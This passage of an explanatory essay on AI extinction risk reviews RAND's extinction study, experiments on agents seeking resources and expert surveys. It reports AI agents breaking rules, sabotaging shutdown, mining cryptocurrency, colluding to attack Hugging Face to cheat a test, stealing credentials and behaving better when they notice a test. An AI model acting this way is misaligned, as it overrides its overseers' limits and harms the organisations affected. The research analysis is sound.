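Nobody can say with any confidence how long an AI's need for human industry would protect people. The protection would end when robots could build and repair one another and run the whole chain that keeps the AI going, from mines and chip factories to power lines, even if they had become good at most jobs long before. Neyer suggests watching for a sealed data centre that machines maintain entirely by themselves, though even that would need chips and electricity from outside.

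After that point, how long the AI still needed people would depend on how fast the robots multiplied. Starting from 10,000 robots, it takes about 20 doublings to outnumber people. That is 20 years if the number doubles every year, but less than two years if it doubles every month. An AI would probably need far fewer robots than that, since most human work goes into feeding, housing and entertaining other humans. The AI could therefore depend on people for decades or stop needing them quite soon, and if it planned ahead, it would have reason to cooperate until then.

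### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

Even an AI that wanted everyone dead might find it hard. In 2025 RAND, an American research institute known for its work on nuclear strategy, published a study of whether AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who led it, described the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to prove it wrong. They didn't ask whether an AI would want to kill people, only whether it could. They counted nothing short of the death of every human being, and looked at three means:

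| Means | What the team concluded |
|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Probably not enough, even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads |
| Engineered diseases | A plausible extinction threat, but the AI would also have to reach communities that isolated themselves |
| Changing the climate | Carbon dioxide would not be enough, but a few hundred million tonnes of much stronger greenhouse gases could leave nowhere habitable |

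Nuclear explosions couldn't reach everyone directly, and the team found even strikes on the most flammable places would put less ash into the air than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs did. There also aren't enough warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 survivors, and Vermeer says a few thousand could be enough for the species to recover. But the team thought several diseases together could probably kill almost everyone they reached.

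The finding about greenhouse gases is the most worrying because it doesn't depend on any new science. Factories can already make these gases on an industrial scale, and the gases last for hundreds or thousands of years. The amount required is less than the mass of plastic that people produce each year, though an AI would still have to get it made without anyone stopping it.

Vermeer's team concluded that to cause human extinction, an AI would have to adopt it as an objective, control the necessary physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep operating after society collapsed. Vermeer thinks developers could plausibly build such an AI, perhaps without meaning to. The first requirement applies to deliberate extermination, but not to MIRI's scenario, in which an AI's industry overheats the planet and kills people as a side effect. Vermeer says that none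 of his team's scenarios could happen by accident. That is true of a secret plan to release greenhouse gases, but waste heat from an AI's own machines could kill people without the AI intending it.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, replied in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that a superintelligence wouldn't be limited to these three means. It also argued that an AI could take control without killing everyone. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly one death for every 8,000 people in the country. Once in control, an AI could kill the remaining humans without hurry and by any method.

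The Dutch surrendered to an army that was already in their country, and an AI would need some equivalent, whether robots or human supporters. But the Observatory is right that the RAND team used a very demanding standard. Their results are good evidence that killing everyone would be difficult while people could still organise and fight back. They are much weaker evidence that people would survive for long after losing control, and no evidence that people would keep control in the first place.

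## Whether present AI systems seek resources

AI agents can now work on their own for long enough that researchers can check whether they acquire resources. But an agent that can acquire resources may never do so, just as someone who can pick locks may never break into anything. An agent may also acquire resources for no particular purpose, as a kleptomaniac steals things she has no use for. Instrumental convergence is a claim about acquiring resources as a means to an end, as a man does when he steals a car because he is late for work. To test it directly, researchers would have to check whether an AI takes resources because they help with its goal, and whether AIs with very different goals do the same.

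### What agents can do when told to

Ability is the easiest of these to demonstrate, because researchers can tell a model what to do. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), researchers told an agent to break into a web server, find its login details and start a second agent with orders to install the same model on that server and run it there. This is a prototype of a computer virus that carries its own AI and runs on its victims' computing power. The experiment is not evidence that a model would do this unasked, since the researchers also told the agent not to stop until the second agent was running.

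### Tests with a forbidden shortcut

It is harder to find out what a model will do when nobody has told it to seek resources. In one set of experiments on self-preservation, models working on simple maths problems often sabotaged attempts to shut them down. A 2025 analysis by Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda suggests that ambiguous instructions explain much of this behaviour. If a model is told to finish its work and also told that it is about to be shut down, it may be unclear which takes priority.

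Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, tried to avoid this problem. They gave ten models seven computing tasks, each with an approved procedure and a shortcut. In one task, a team is about to run out of cloud-computing credits. The agent can ask for an extension, or it can take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In another, it has to submit a training job before a deadline and could use someone else's account, which has more computing power. In other tasks, the shortcut is to disable the controls that will shut down a machine.

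The prompt never mentions the shortcut. The agent has to find it in the files, which usually also contain the rule against using it. Software then checks what the agent changed, so the main score doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation of the agent's intentions.

Each model did every job three times under eight sets of conditions, which makes 1,680 runs. Agents took the shortcut in 86 of them, or 5.1%. Some conditions made a large difference:

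| Status of the shortcut | Approved procedure | Shortcuts taken in 210 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden but useful | Works | 4 |
| Forbidden but useful, and the prompt calls success critical | Works | 4 |
| Forbidden but useful | Blocked | 37 |
| Permitted and useful | Works | 17 |
| Permitted but useless | Works | 1 |

The last two rows bear most directly on instrumental convergence. The rules permitted the shortcut in both, but agents took it 17 times when it helped and once when it didn't, so they seem to have taken it mostly because it was useful. A sensible employee would also use a permitted shortcut, so that alone is not worrying. The row with the blocked procedure is more worrying, because agents broke a rule in 37 runs to get the job done, though they obeyed it in more than four fifths of the runs. Telling them that success was critical made no difference, which is mildly reassuring,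 but these stakes existed only in the prompt.

The models also differed greatly. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took a shortcut. In a small follow-up with the Gemini models, a reminder of the policy reduced shortcuts under the blocked condition from 13 in 18 runs to 4. These results support the sceptics' view that a model's training and instructions matter a great deal, and that a capable agent won't necessarily take whatever would help it.

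The agents that broke rules also seem to have had limited goals. In one run of the credits job, GLM-5.1 was 500 credits short after the approved steps failed. It broke the rules by taking 500 from another team, and wrote that the finance department would sort it out later. GPT-5.5, in the same position, reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished. GLM-5.1 didn't take extra credits in case it needed them, whereas Bostrom's 32-paperclip AI might have.

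### Looking for more than the task requires

Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026), in *SysAdmin*, looked for agents that take more than they need. They put seven models in charge of a simulated computer and gave them maintenance tasks, such as creating an account that lets an auditor read some files. An agent that also gave itself full control of the machine would count as power-seeking.

An AI judge read the records of 2,800 tasks and flagged 51. Human checkers rejected 11 of those, leaving 40, or 1.4% of the tasks. Before the human review, resource acquisition, which included hoarding computing power and collecting unnecessary data, averaged 0.87%. When Azarm and colleagues explicitly told Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire extra privileges, the judge flagged all 40 of those runs, so it can at least detect blatant cases.

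Some of the 40 cases may have been mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, at about 5.6%, partly because it could see a list of future tasks and took the list as permission to start on them. But the test may also have missed some power-seeking. Azarm and colleagues told the judge not to count unnecessary use of administrator powers where this was standard practice, and humans checked only a sample of the tasks the judge had passed as harmless.

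Power-seeking was much more common in long tasks. The judge flagged 8.7% of tasks that took 16 to 20 turns, compared with 1.0% of those that took five or fewer. Agents may become less scrupulous when they struggle, or a confused agent may just have more chances to do something odd in a long task. No task in the test lasted more than 25 turns, so the low overall rate is weak evidence about agents that work for days.

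*SysAdmin* produced another example of apparent self-preservation with a more ordinary explanation. Partway through its work, each agent received a security alert, with a valid code, telling it to stop. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60% to 70% of these alerts because it took them for an outsider's trick. Azarm and colleagues scored this separately from power-seeking. An agent that mistakes a real order for fraud could be dangerous, but its refusal doesn't come from needing to survive to achieve its goal.

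### What training does

Another way to test the resource argument is to follow one model through its training. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for getting results, so it might make instrumental goals more common. *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025) examines whether models trained this way are more likely to pursue such goals, and introduces InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 test questions.

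In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) put the same questions to 16 successive versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small open model. The questions cover evading shutdown, hacking, self-copying and several kinds of deception, but not resource acquisition as such. GPT-4o judged whether each answer contained reasoning of this kind.

| Stage of training | Answers with such reasoning, out of 76 |
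|---|---|
| After learning from example answers | 19 |
| After learning which of two answers people prefer | 29 |
| After 200 steps of reinforcement learning | 35 |
| At the end of reinforcement learning | 9 |

Reinforcement learning therefore didn't steadily increase this kind of reasoning. A larger version of the model also reasoned this way less often at the end of training than it had after learning from examples. The exact figures are unreliable, because a second AI judge agreed with GPT-4o on only 69% of answers on average, and 55% at the peak. The test also measures a model's writing rather than its actions.

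The kind of reinforcement learning matters too. OLMo learned from problems whose answers a computer can check, such as maths and coding exercises. Acquiring money or extra computers does little to help a model with these. An agent that can use the internet and other software may be able to earn more reward by breaking into a system, so its training could instead push it towards seeking resources.

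### ROME and the cryptocurrency

Developers have seen AI agents acquire resources during training. *Let It Flow* (2025), which describes the development of an agent called ROME, reports that a firewall detected a burst of security violations from the Alibaba cloud servers where ROME was being trained. The developers found in the logs that the agent had opened a connection to an outside computer and used some of the chips provided for its training to mine cryptocurrency. It had not been prompted to do either. The mining took computing power away from the training, increased costs and exposed the developers to legal risk.

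This is a clear case of an agent diverting resources without being asked. *Let It Flow* calls such behaviour an "instrumental side effect" of training an agent to use tools, but mining is instrumental in Bostrom's sense only if the agent sought money to help with its task. It could instead have been imitating the many online descriptions of people mining cryptocurrency on powerful chips, without any plan for the proceeds. Reinforcement learning can also strengthen an action that just happened to come before a reward. If ROME had no use for the money, it was more like the kleptomaniac than the man late for work.

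### The attack on Hugging Face

The motives are clearer in the incident from which Pachocki drew his example of an alien mind. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that it began with tests of hacking ability in July 2026. Each agent had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a "flag", data that proves it got in. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of these were impossible. Agents stuck on such tasks began leaving messages for one another, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. They got onto the internet and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, where they hoped to find help with cheating on the test.

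METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated with Greenblatt, a researcher from Redwood Research. Greenblatt's summary of the investigation (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) used an AI to classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. The AI found that 97 wanted access to the program that would score their work or information about it, 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 66 had a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials. An agent could have several motives, and the investigators had no time to check the classifications in detail.

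The agents obtained some private data and many internal credentials from Hugging Face. They also gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says no customer data was affected. It quarantined the main model involved and delayed some of its most advanced training.

None of this improved the agents' scores. Most of them had already worked out the right flag by cheating, but they believed the scoring program would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check.

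This is the best real-world evidence so far for the resource argument. Agents with different tasks sought the same credentials and access because they thought these would help. According to OpenAI, some stopped thinking about their own tasks and pursued whatever might be useful to the group. But their goals were less varied than they seem, since every agent wanted to pass the same test. They had also been instructed to hack something as part of the test, and OpenAI had reduced its usual safeguards.

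Training probably contributed as well. OpenAI found that agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools during one of the main model's training runs, and that the training then reinforced this behavior. The agents may therefore have attacked Hugging Face partly out of habit. It matters for the theory whether an agent steals credentials from habit or because it has worked out that they would be useful, since a habit that came from one company's training is poor evidence about agents in general. The difference may not matter much in practice.

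The agents also did less to preserve themselves than a simple version of the theory predicts. Greenblatt describes agents that ended their own runs to collect information for the others. This fits Bostrom's exception for agents with many copies.

### What the companies report about their models

Some of Anthropic's tests, like OpenAI's, reached outside systems. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which its Claude models might have had internet access, and found three incidents in which the models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. It later found a fourth in a set of transcripts that the search had missed. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1, the document that reports the model's test results.

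OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely to make unauthorised transactions, gain excessive access or get around controls in realistic browsing and office settings than GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the Hugging Face attack. But Astra mentions much more often in its reasoning that it is being tested. The AI news site Transformer reports that Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, concluded that this made its tests of Astra much less useful. A model that behaves well because it has noticed a test may behave differently when it thinks nobody is checking. By contrast, Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found clear signs that a model suspected a test in only 11 of their 1,680 transcripts, though a model can suspect one without saying so.

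### Agents that pay their own bills

During the Hugging Face attack, the models kept running on OpenAI's computers, so someone could have shut them down. The policy writer Dean Ball points out in *On the Loose*, his Hyperdimensional essay about the incident, that the agents didn't copy themselves elsewhere or try to get replacement computing power, which they would have had reason to do if they had been trying to survive a shutdown.

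Ball thinks other agents will soon seek resources. He expects "self-sovereign" agents, a term he takes from the AI researcher Dawn Song, which will earn money, rent their own computers and move between cloud companies. Some may escape from a laboratory, and people may release others on purpose. Ball says he has met people, some of them wealthy, who intend to do so. He suggests that the agents might do freelance work online, but competition could push their pay down to what it costs to run them, so many may turn to fraud, hacking or blackmail.

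His reasoning is close to Omohundro's, but agents that have to pay for their own computers could come to seek money even if most AI systems had no such tendency. Agents that earned too little would stop running, and those that earned more could afford to run more copies. Eventually, most of the remaining agents would be good at getting money, whatever their goals. LeCun and Zador's point that AI didn't evolve by natural selection would be much less reassuring about a population like this.

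Ball calls the arrival of such agents inevitable, a stronger claim than his evidence supports. The OpenAI agents went rogue but never paid for their own computers, and he admits that operating independently may not be very profitable for an AI. If so, the price of computing power would limit their numbers. He opposes a complete ban because it would push agents that could earn money legally into crime. He wants every agent to have a permanent identity, so that companies could refuse to deal with criminal ones and freeze their assets. He doesn't think human extinction is likely.

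### Lessons from the ape-language studies

In the 1970s, several research teams tried to teach sign language to apes. The psychologist Herbert Terrace raised a chimpanzee called Nim and at first thought Nim was making sentences. When Terrace studied the videotapes, he found that Nim was mostly responding to prompts from his teachers, often by repeating their signs.

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2025) see mistakes in research on AI "scheming" (secretly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals) that resemble those in past research on apes. The ape researchers were too ready to see human traits in animals, relied too much on anecdotes and descriptions, and lacked a strong theory of what they were testing. Summerfield and colleagues urge AI researchers not to repeat these mistakes.

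The criticism applies to some of the evidence about resources. ROME's mining is an anecdote, and people can easily read a human motive into it. The agents at OpenAI called themselves a "swarm" and wrote excitedly about their discoveries, but a model trained on human writing will sound like a person regardless of what is going on inside it. Rajamanoharan and Nanda found a duller explanation for a dramatic result about shutdown, as Terrace did when he looked at his tapes again.

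The criticism applies less to *Instrumental Choices*, which compared matched conditions and scored agents' actions rather than their explanations. It also doesn't make the Hugging Face attack less serious. A chimpanzee that only copies its teachers hasn't learned a language, but an agent that takes credentials has them even if it was only copying hackers it had read about. The agent's motive matters mainly for predicting what it will do next.

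### What better evidence would look like

A more direct test would give agents running on the same model unrelated goals, such as designing a bridge, translating a novel or finding a bug in a program. Each agent would have a chance to acquire a resource that could help with any of these goals, such as extra computing power, but in some runs the resource would make no difference to the result. If the agents sought it whenever it helped, whatever their goal, and otherwise left it alone, that would be much stronger evidence for instrumental convergence than any single theft. *Instrumental Choices* varied how useful the shortcut was, but each job had its own shortcut, so the test couldn't show whether agents with different goals converge on the same resource.

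The tests would also have to last longer. An agent that will finish in 25 turns has little time to benefit from more computing power, so it wouldn't be expected to acquire much even if the resource argument is right. Azarm and colleagues suggest tasks that take days or weeks. Researchers could then gradually increase both what the agent would gain and the harm it would have to do to others. An agent that borrows 500 credits but won't steal a customer's savings has some scruples, and it would be useful to know whether it would keep to them if it had more to gain.

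Models that recognise tests are a harder problem, which researchers could partly solve by studying what agents do in ordinary use. Companies that report incidents could say how many transcripts they searched, as Anthropic did, so that others can judge how rare the behaviour is. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues suggest looking inside models for signs that they are about to take a shortcut as a means to an end. Researchers could also check what agents do with extra resources once the job is finished. An agent that gives them back probably wanted them only for that job, while one that keeps them without being asked may be planning further ahead than its task requires.

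## The large surveys of AI researchers by AI Impacts

Experiments on present systems can't show what a superintelligence would do, so people arguing about the danger often appeal to what AI researchers believe. The best-known evidence is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which Katja Grace of AI Impacts led in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2024 results had apparently not been published by early December 2026, so the latest figures date from October 2023. The researchers surveyed then had never seen AI agents mine cryptocurrency or attack another company, and many may have changed their minds since.

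### Whom AI Impacts asked

In 2016 AI Impacts sent survey invitations to everyone who had published the year before at NeurIPS (then called NIPS) or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. In 2022 it wrote to a random half of the recent authors at the same conferences, about 4,300 people, and 738 (17%) responded. The 2023 survey, reported by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, added three more conferences and a journal. Of the 18,459 authors with working email addresses, 2,778 (15%) responded.

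They tried several ways of getting a broad range of people to answer. They offered $50 to a test group and nothing to another of the same size. The paid group responded at a much higher rate, so they offered everyone $50 for the survey, which took about 16 minutes. They also announced the survey in advance and sent at least four reminders. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people with strong feelings about extinction would have no special reason to take part or refuse.

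Most questions went to a random subset of respondents, which kept the survey short. Only about a quarter of respondents answered a particular question about extinction, and some critics wrongly thought the rest had skipped it. In 2023, an average of 96% of the people who saw a question answered it, and 95% of respondents finished the survey. Only 73% finished in 2022, so dropouts could have distorted that round more.

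### Answers about extinction and disempowerment

The 2023 survey asked about catastrophe in two ways. For one question, respondents were asked to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist at some point, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is a lower bar than superintelligence, since the machines need not be much better. Respondents then divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

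The survey also asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Some respondents instead saw a version that named a cause, "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and others saw one that covered only the next 100 years. The 2023 answers were:

| Question | Answers | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
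|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run outcome, if high-level machine intelligence exists | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Extinction or disempowerment because people can't control AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Extinction or disempowerment within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The mean was much higher than the median. For the general question about extinction or disempowerment, the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which adapted the question for an audience at Harvard. Suppose, for example, that seven researchers answer 0%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 75%. The median is the middle answer, 5%. The mean is their sum divided by seven, about 16%, because the highest answer pulls it up. If that answer were 40% instead of 75%, the mean would fall to 11% and the median wouldn't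 change. You can't tell from either number that three of the seven put the risk at 10% or more while another three put it at 2% or less.

The median was oddly higher for the question about control (10%) than for the broader question (5%). Losing control of AI is only one way in which AI could cause extinction or disempowerment, so a catastrophe of that kind can't be more likely than all kinds combined. Different people answered the two questions, but AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, and the same pattern appeared in 2022. Naming a cause may have made the catastrophe easier to imagine. Whatever the reason, it would be a mistake to read much into the difference.

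In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones. But 48% of these optimists, or about a third of all respondents, still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. These views are consistent, just as a patient can expect an operation to go well and still be alarmed by a one-in-twenty chance of dying from it. Many of the pessimists were just as uncertain, with 59% giving at least a 5% chance to an extremely good outcome.

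The median probability respondents gave to extremely bad outcomes was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The share who gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023, even though researchers had come to expect powerful AI sooner. Some of that fall could be because more people dropped out of the survey in 2022. The conferences added in 2023 probably explain little of it, because Grace and colleagues found that researchers who published there held much the same opinions as the others.

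### Why the forecasts say both 2047 and 2116

The 2023 respondents gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of being possible by 2047, and "full automation of labor" a 50% chance by 2116. Full automation means that, for every occupation, someone could build machines that do the work better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions were about what would be feasible, not what companies would choose to do.

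A surgeon's job consists of tasks such as examining patients, operating and explaining the results. If machines could do every task better and more cheaply, it is hard to see why surgeons' work would take another 69 years to automate. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what explains the gap, which also appeared in 2016 and 2022. Respondents answered the automation question after questions about particular jobs, including one in which they named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated, and thinking about a difficult job may have made full automation seem further away. The two questions also differed in that only the one about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

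A smaller change in wording also had a large effect. The survey asked half the respondents how many years it would take for the chance of a milestone to reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and asked the other half how likely the milestone was within certain numbers of years, such as 10 or 20. For high-level machine intelligence, people asked for years put the 50% point 17 years away, while people asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues combined the two groups to get the date of 2047. They fitted a curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average reached 50%.

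The changes between rounds are more informative than the dates, because AI Impacts kept the wording almost the same. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 to 2047, and the forecast for full automation moved from 2164 to 2116. So researchers came to expect powerful AI sooner, whichever question they answered. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review published in April 2026, still uses the 2023 round, but lists the effects of wording and of who takes part among the limitations of such surveys.

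### What respondents thought of particular steps

A respondent could give a 5% chance of catastrophe without having heard of instrumental convergence. Respondents weren't asked to justify their estimates, but other questions covered parts of the argument.

Respondents to the 2023 survey estimated how likely it was that at least some of the most advanced AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. The median respondent gave only one trait, taking actions to attain power, less than an even chance. This is some evidence that most researchers in 2023 didn't accept the resource argument in its strongest form. But a person who thinks power-seeking is unlikely can still put the chance of catastrophe at 5%. Some respondents might also answer differently after the attack on Hugging Face.

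Another set of questions summarised Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI would carry out people's requests literally, even if the result was not what they wanted. Of the respondents who saw it, 54% said it pointed to a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought the problem was harder than others in AI. Respondents generally didn't think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems. In a separate question, 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, up from 49% in 2016.

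The median respondent thought the argument for Good's intelligence explosion had about an even chance of being broadly correct. The median forecast was a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and a 60% chance within thirty. The typical respondent therefore thought superintelligence would probably come, though not suddenly, which would give people more time to notice a problem than MIRI expects.

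### Whether worried researchers were more likely to respond

About 85% of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 didn't take part. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected that researchers who weren't worried about AI were less likely to open the survey. People who choose to engage with a subject can have unusual views on it. The Harvard audience, for example, gave a median of about 50% to a similar question before the event began.

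Grace replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that 15% is a normal response rate for such a large survey, and that a later survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues got only 4%. This is a fair defence of how AI Impacts ran the survey, but a sample with a normal response rate can still be biased, depending on how much the people who didn't respond differ from those who did.

It wouldn't take a big difference to move the median. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Call them the worried group. If worried researchers were more likely to respond, the true share among all the researchers invited would be smaller:

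| Worried researchers' chance of responding, compared with others | True share who are worried |
|---|---|
| The same | 58% |
| 1.5 times as high | 48% |
| Twice as high | 41% |
| Five times as high | 22% |

If worried researchers were more than about 1.4 times as likely to respond as the others, the median for the whole field would be below 5%. But even if they were five times as likely, more than a fifth of the field would give at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. The finding that many researchers take the danger seriously is therefore much more reliable than the exact median.

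Grace has several reasons to doubt that the bias was large. The invitation didn't mention risk, and few people who started the survey quit partway through. In 2022 she tried sending invitations with different logos, including MIRI's, and the response rates were about the same, though she says this wasn't a careful experiment. In 2023 the team compared a random sample of respondents with one of nonrespondents. People working in industry were only 61% as common among the respondents as among the nonrespondents, but the median answer on extinction was 5% in both industry and academia. People in Asia were also less likely to respond. The median among respondents who had studied in Asia was 10%, so getting more of them to answer might have raised the overall figure.

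Her best evidence comes from a question about how much respondents had thought about the social effects of machines smarter than humans. Only 10.3% said "a great deal", so specialists in AI safety can't have made up much of the sample. Among people who had thought about it "a little" or "very little", the median chance of extinction or disempowerment was still 5%. People who had thought so little about the subject are unlikely to have filled in the survey because of it.

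This is a strong reply to the charge that the 5% median came from people already committed to worrying about AI. It doesn't completely rule out selective response, because people with a vague unease about AI might also be more willing to answer questions about its future. Some researchers also refuse on principle. In 2024 AI Impacts let people who declined explain why, and two of the twelve who replied mentioned wanting to prevent consequences they expected from this kind of research.

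The evidence also casts doubt on treating 5% as an expert judgement. If people who have hardly considered the subject give the same median as everyone else, many of the answers may be first impressions. Respondents who had thought about it a lot gave a median of 9%, but that doesn't show that 9% is closer to the truth. Thinking about the danger may have worried them, or they may have thought about it because they were already worried.

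### Criticism of the questions and the funding

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected objections from researchers soon after the 2023 results came out. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. He thought many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective" and objected to being told to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist.

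The assumption that such machines will be built affects how the answers should be read. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that anyone will ever build them, and a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if they do. The researcher should answer 10%, although they put the overall chance of disaster from this source at 5%. Quoting that answer without the assumption doubles their estimate. But the direct questions about extinction and disempowerment didn't include the assumption, and their medians were just as high or higher. So the assumption can't explain the main result, though being asked about extinction more than once may still make it seem like a more serious possibility.

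Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part in the survey and later regretted it. He complained that the questions about extinction didn't specify how it would happen. Most of them do combine very different causes. One respondent might have imagined a superintelligence taking resources, another a terrorist using AI to design a virus. The question about losing control of AI is more specific, but it leaves out why the AI would be dangerous and what it would do. His criticism therefore still applies, and nobody can tell from the survey how many researchers accept the argument about resources.

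The survey questions also leave the outcome unclear, which Grace herself counts as a serious limitation. They combine extinction with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and some respondents wrote that they had other catastrophes in mind. The survey therefore doesn't support the January 2024 headlines, described in Scientific American, that said researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Some of the 5% may refer to futures in which people are alive but no longer in charge, and the median respondent's estimate for extinction alone could be much lower.

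Critics also pointed to the survey's funders, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. AI Impacts has received money from other organisations connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with the resources available and has become more concerned about AI. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has studied its campaigns, told Scientific American that some people in AI think the movement's focus on existential risk comes at the expense of other issues. Grace answers that funding for this kind of work is easy to find, so there is little reason to please anyone. She adds that much of the money was spent on paying respondents in order to reduce bias, which would be strange if the aim were to create it.

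That makes deliberate distortion unlikely. AI Impacts also registered its plan for the 2023 analysis in advance and published the questions and the anonymised data, so critics can check its results. But funders can also influence a field by deciding which questions get studied, which Grace's reply doesn't address. The survey did ask about other dangers, and 86% of respondents thought the spread of false information by AI deserved substantial or extreme concern, though newspapers paid much more attention to extinction.

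Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, objected that AI Impacts had left out the leading conferences on AI ethics. She also suspected that junior researchers would be more likely to respond because they get less email. She was right that they were more likely to respond, as researchers with at least 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to do so as the average person invited. This made little difference to the results, because 59% of these highly cited researchers gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, compared with 58% of all respondents. The share was lower, at 48%, among people who had worked in their field for at least 20 years. The omission of the ethics conferences is a real gap, because nobody knows how researchers who publish there would have answered.

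### What researchers mean by 5%

People who rarely deal with small probabilities may write "5%" when they mean "very unlikely". In a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues, college graduates estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction. Those who first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X" gave estimates nearly a million times lower than the others did.

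Grace doubts that the same problem explains the ESPAI results. A researcher who meant 0.0001% but felt obliged to type a whole number would presumably type 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents gave 10% or more, and it would be strange if they all meant tiny chances. She also notes that only one study has found such a huge effect, and that AI researchers have more mathematical training than most graduates.

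Her reply is a good answer to the idea that respondents were just rounding up, but a weaker one to the suspicion that many had no definite probability in mind until they were asked. A person with a vague sense of danger might type 5% on an ordinary form and "1 in 10,000" after reading about lightning, without being able to say which was better. AI Impacts could test this by showing the lightning example to a random half of its next sample. Until someone runs this test on AI researchers, the exact percentages deserve little weight.

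Dietterich doubts that most respondents analyzed the risks carefully, and would rather fund research on each risk. Grace agrees that the forecasts are rough, but thinks they are still useful because people used to claim that nobody who worked in AI was worried about extinction, and the survey shows that this was false. The survey can show this even if the researchers are poor forecasters, as long as they reported their beliefs honestly.

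There is already evidence that the surveyed researchers weren't especially good forecasters. In 2023 they expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, but AI was solving such problems within three years.

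## Other surveys, public estimates and why experts disagree

Other surveys give figures that differ from the ESPAI median of 5% but mostly don't conflict with it, because they asked different people different questions. When researchers could name any worry, only about 3% named existential risk. A group of leading figures in AI safety put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 at 25%. Some of the disagreement is real, though, since researchers also give very different answers to the same question.

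### What researchers worry about most

A team at University College London (UCL) let researchers choose the danger themselves. O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, describe a survey that ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024. They emailed 99,516 authors of recent AI papers and analysed 4,260 responses. One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They sorted the 3,718 written answers into categories, and put some answers in two or three. These are some of the categories:

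| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Deliberate harmful use | 10.6% |
| Incorrect or inappropriate use | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Loss of human agency or meaning through automation | 1.0% |

No single worry was very common, and existential risk came up about a third as often as the most common one. The answers about alignment and loss of agency overlap with the concerns of people who fear superintelligence, but adding both to existential risk gives at most 8.4%.

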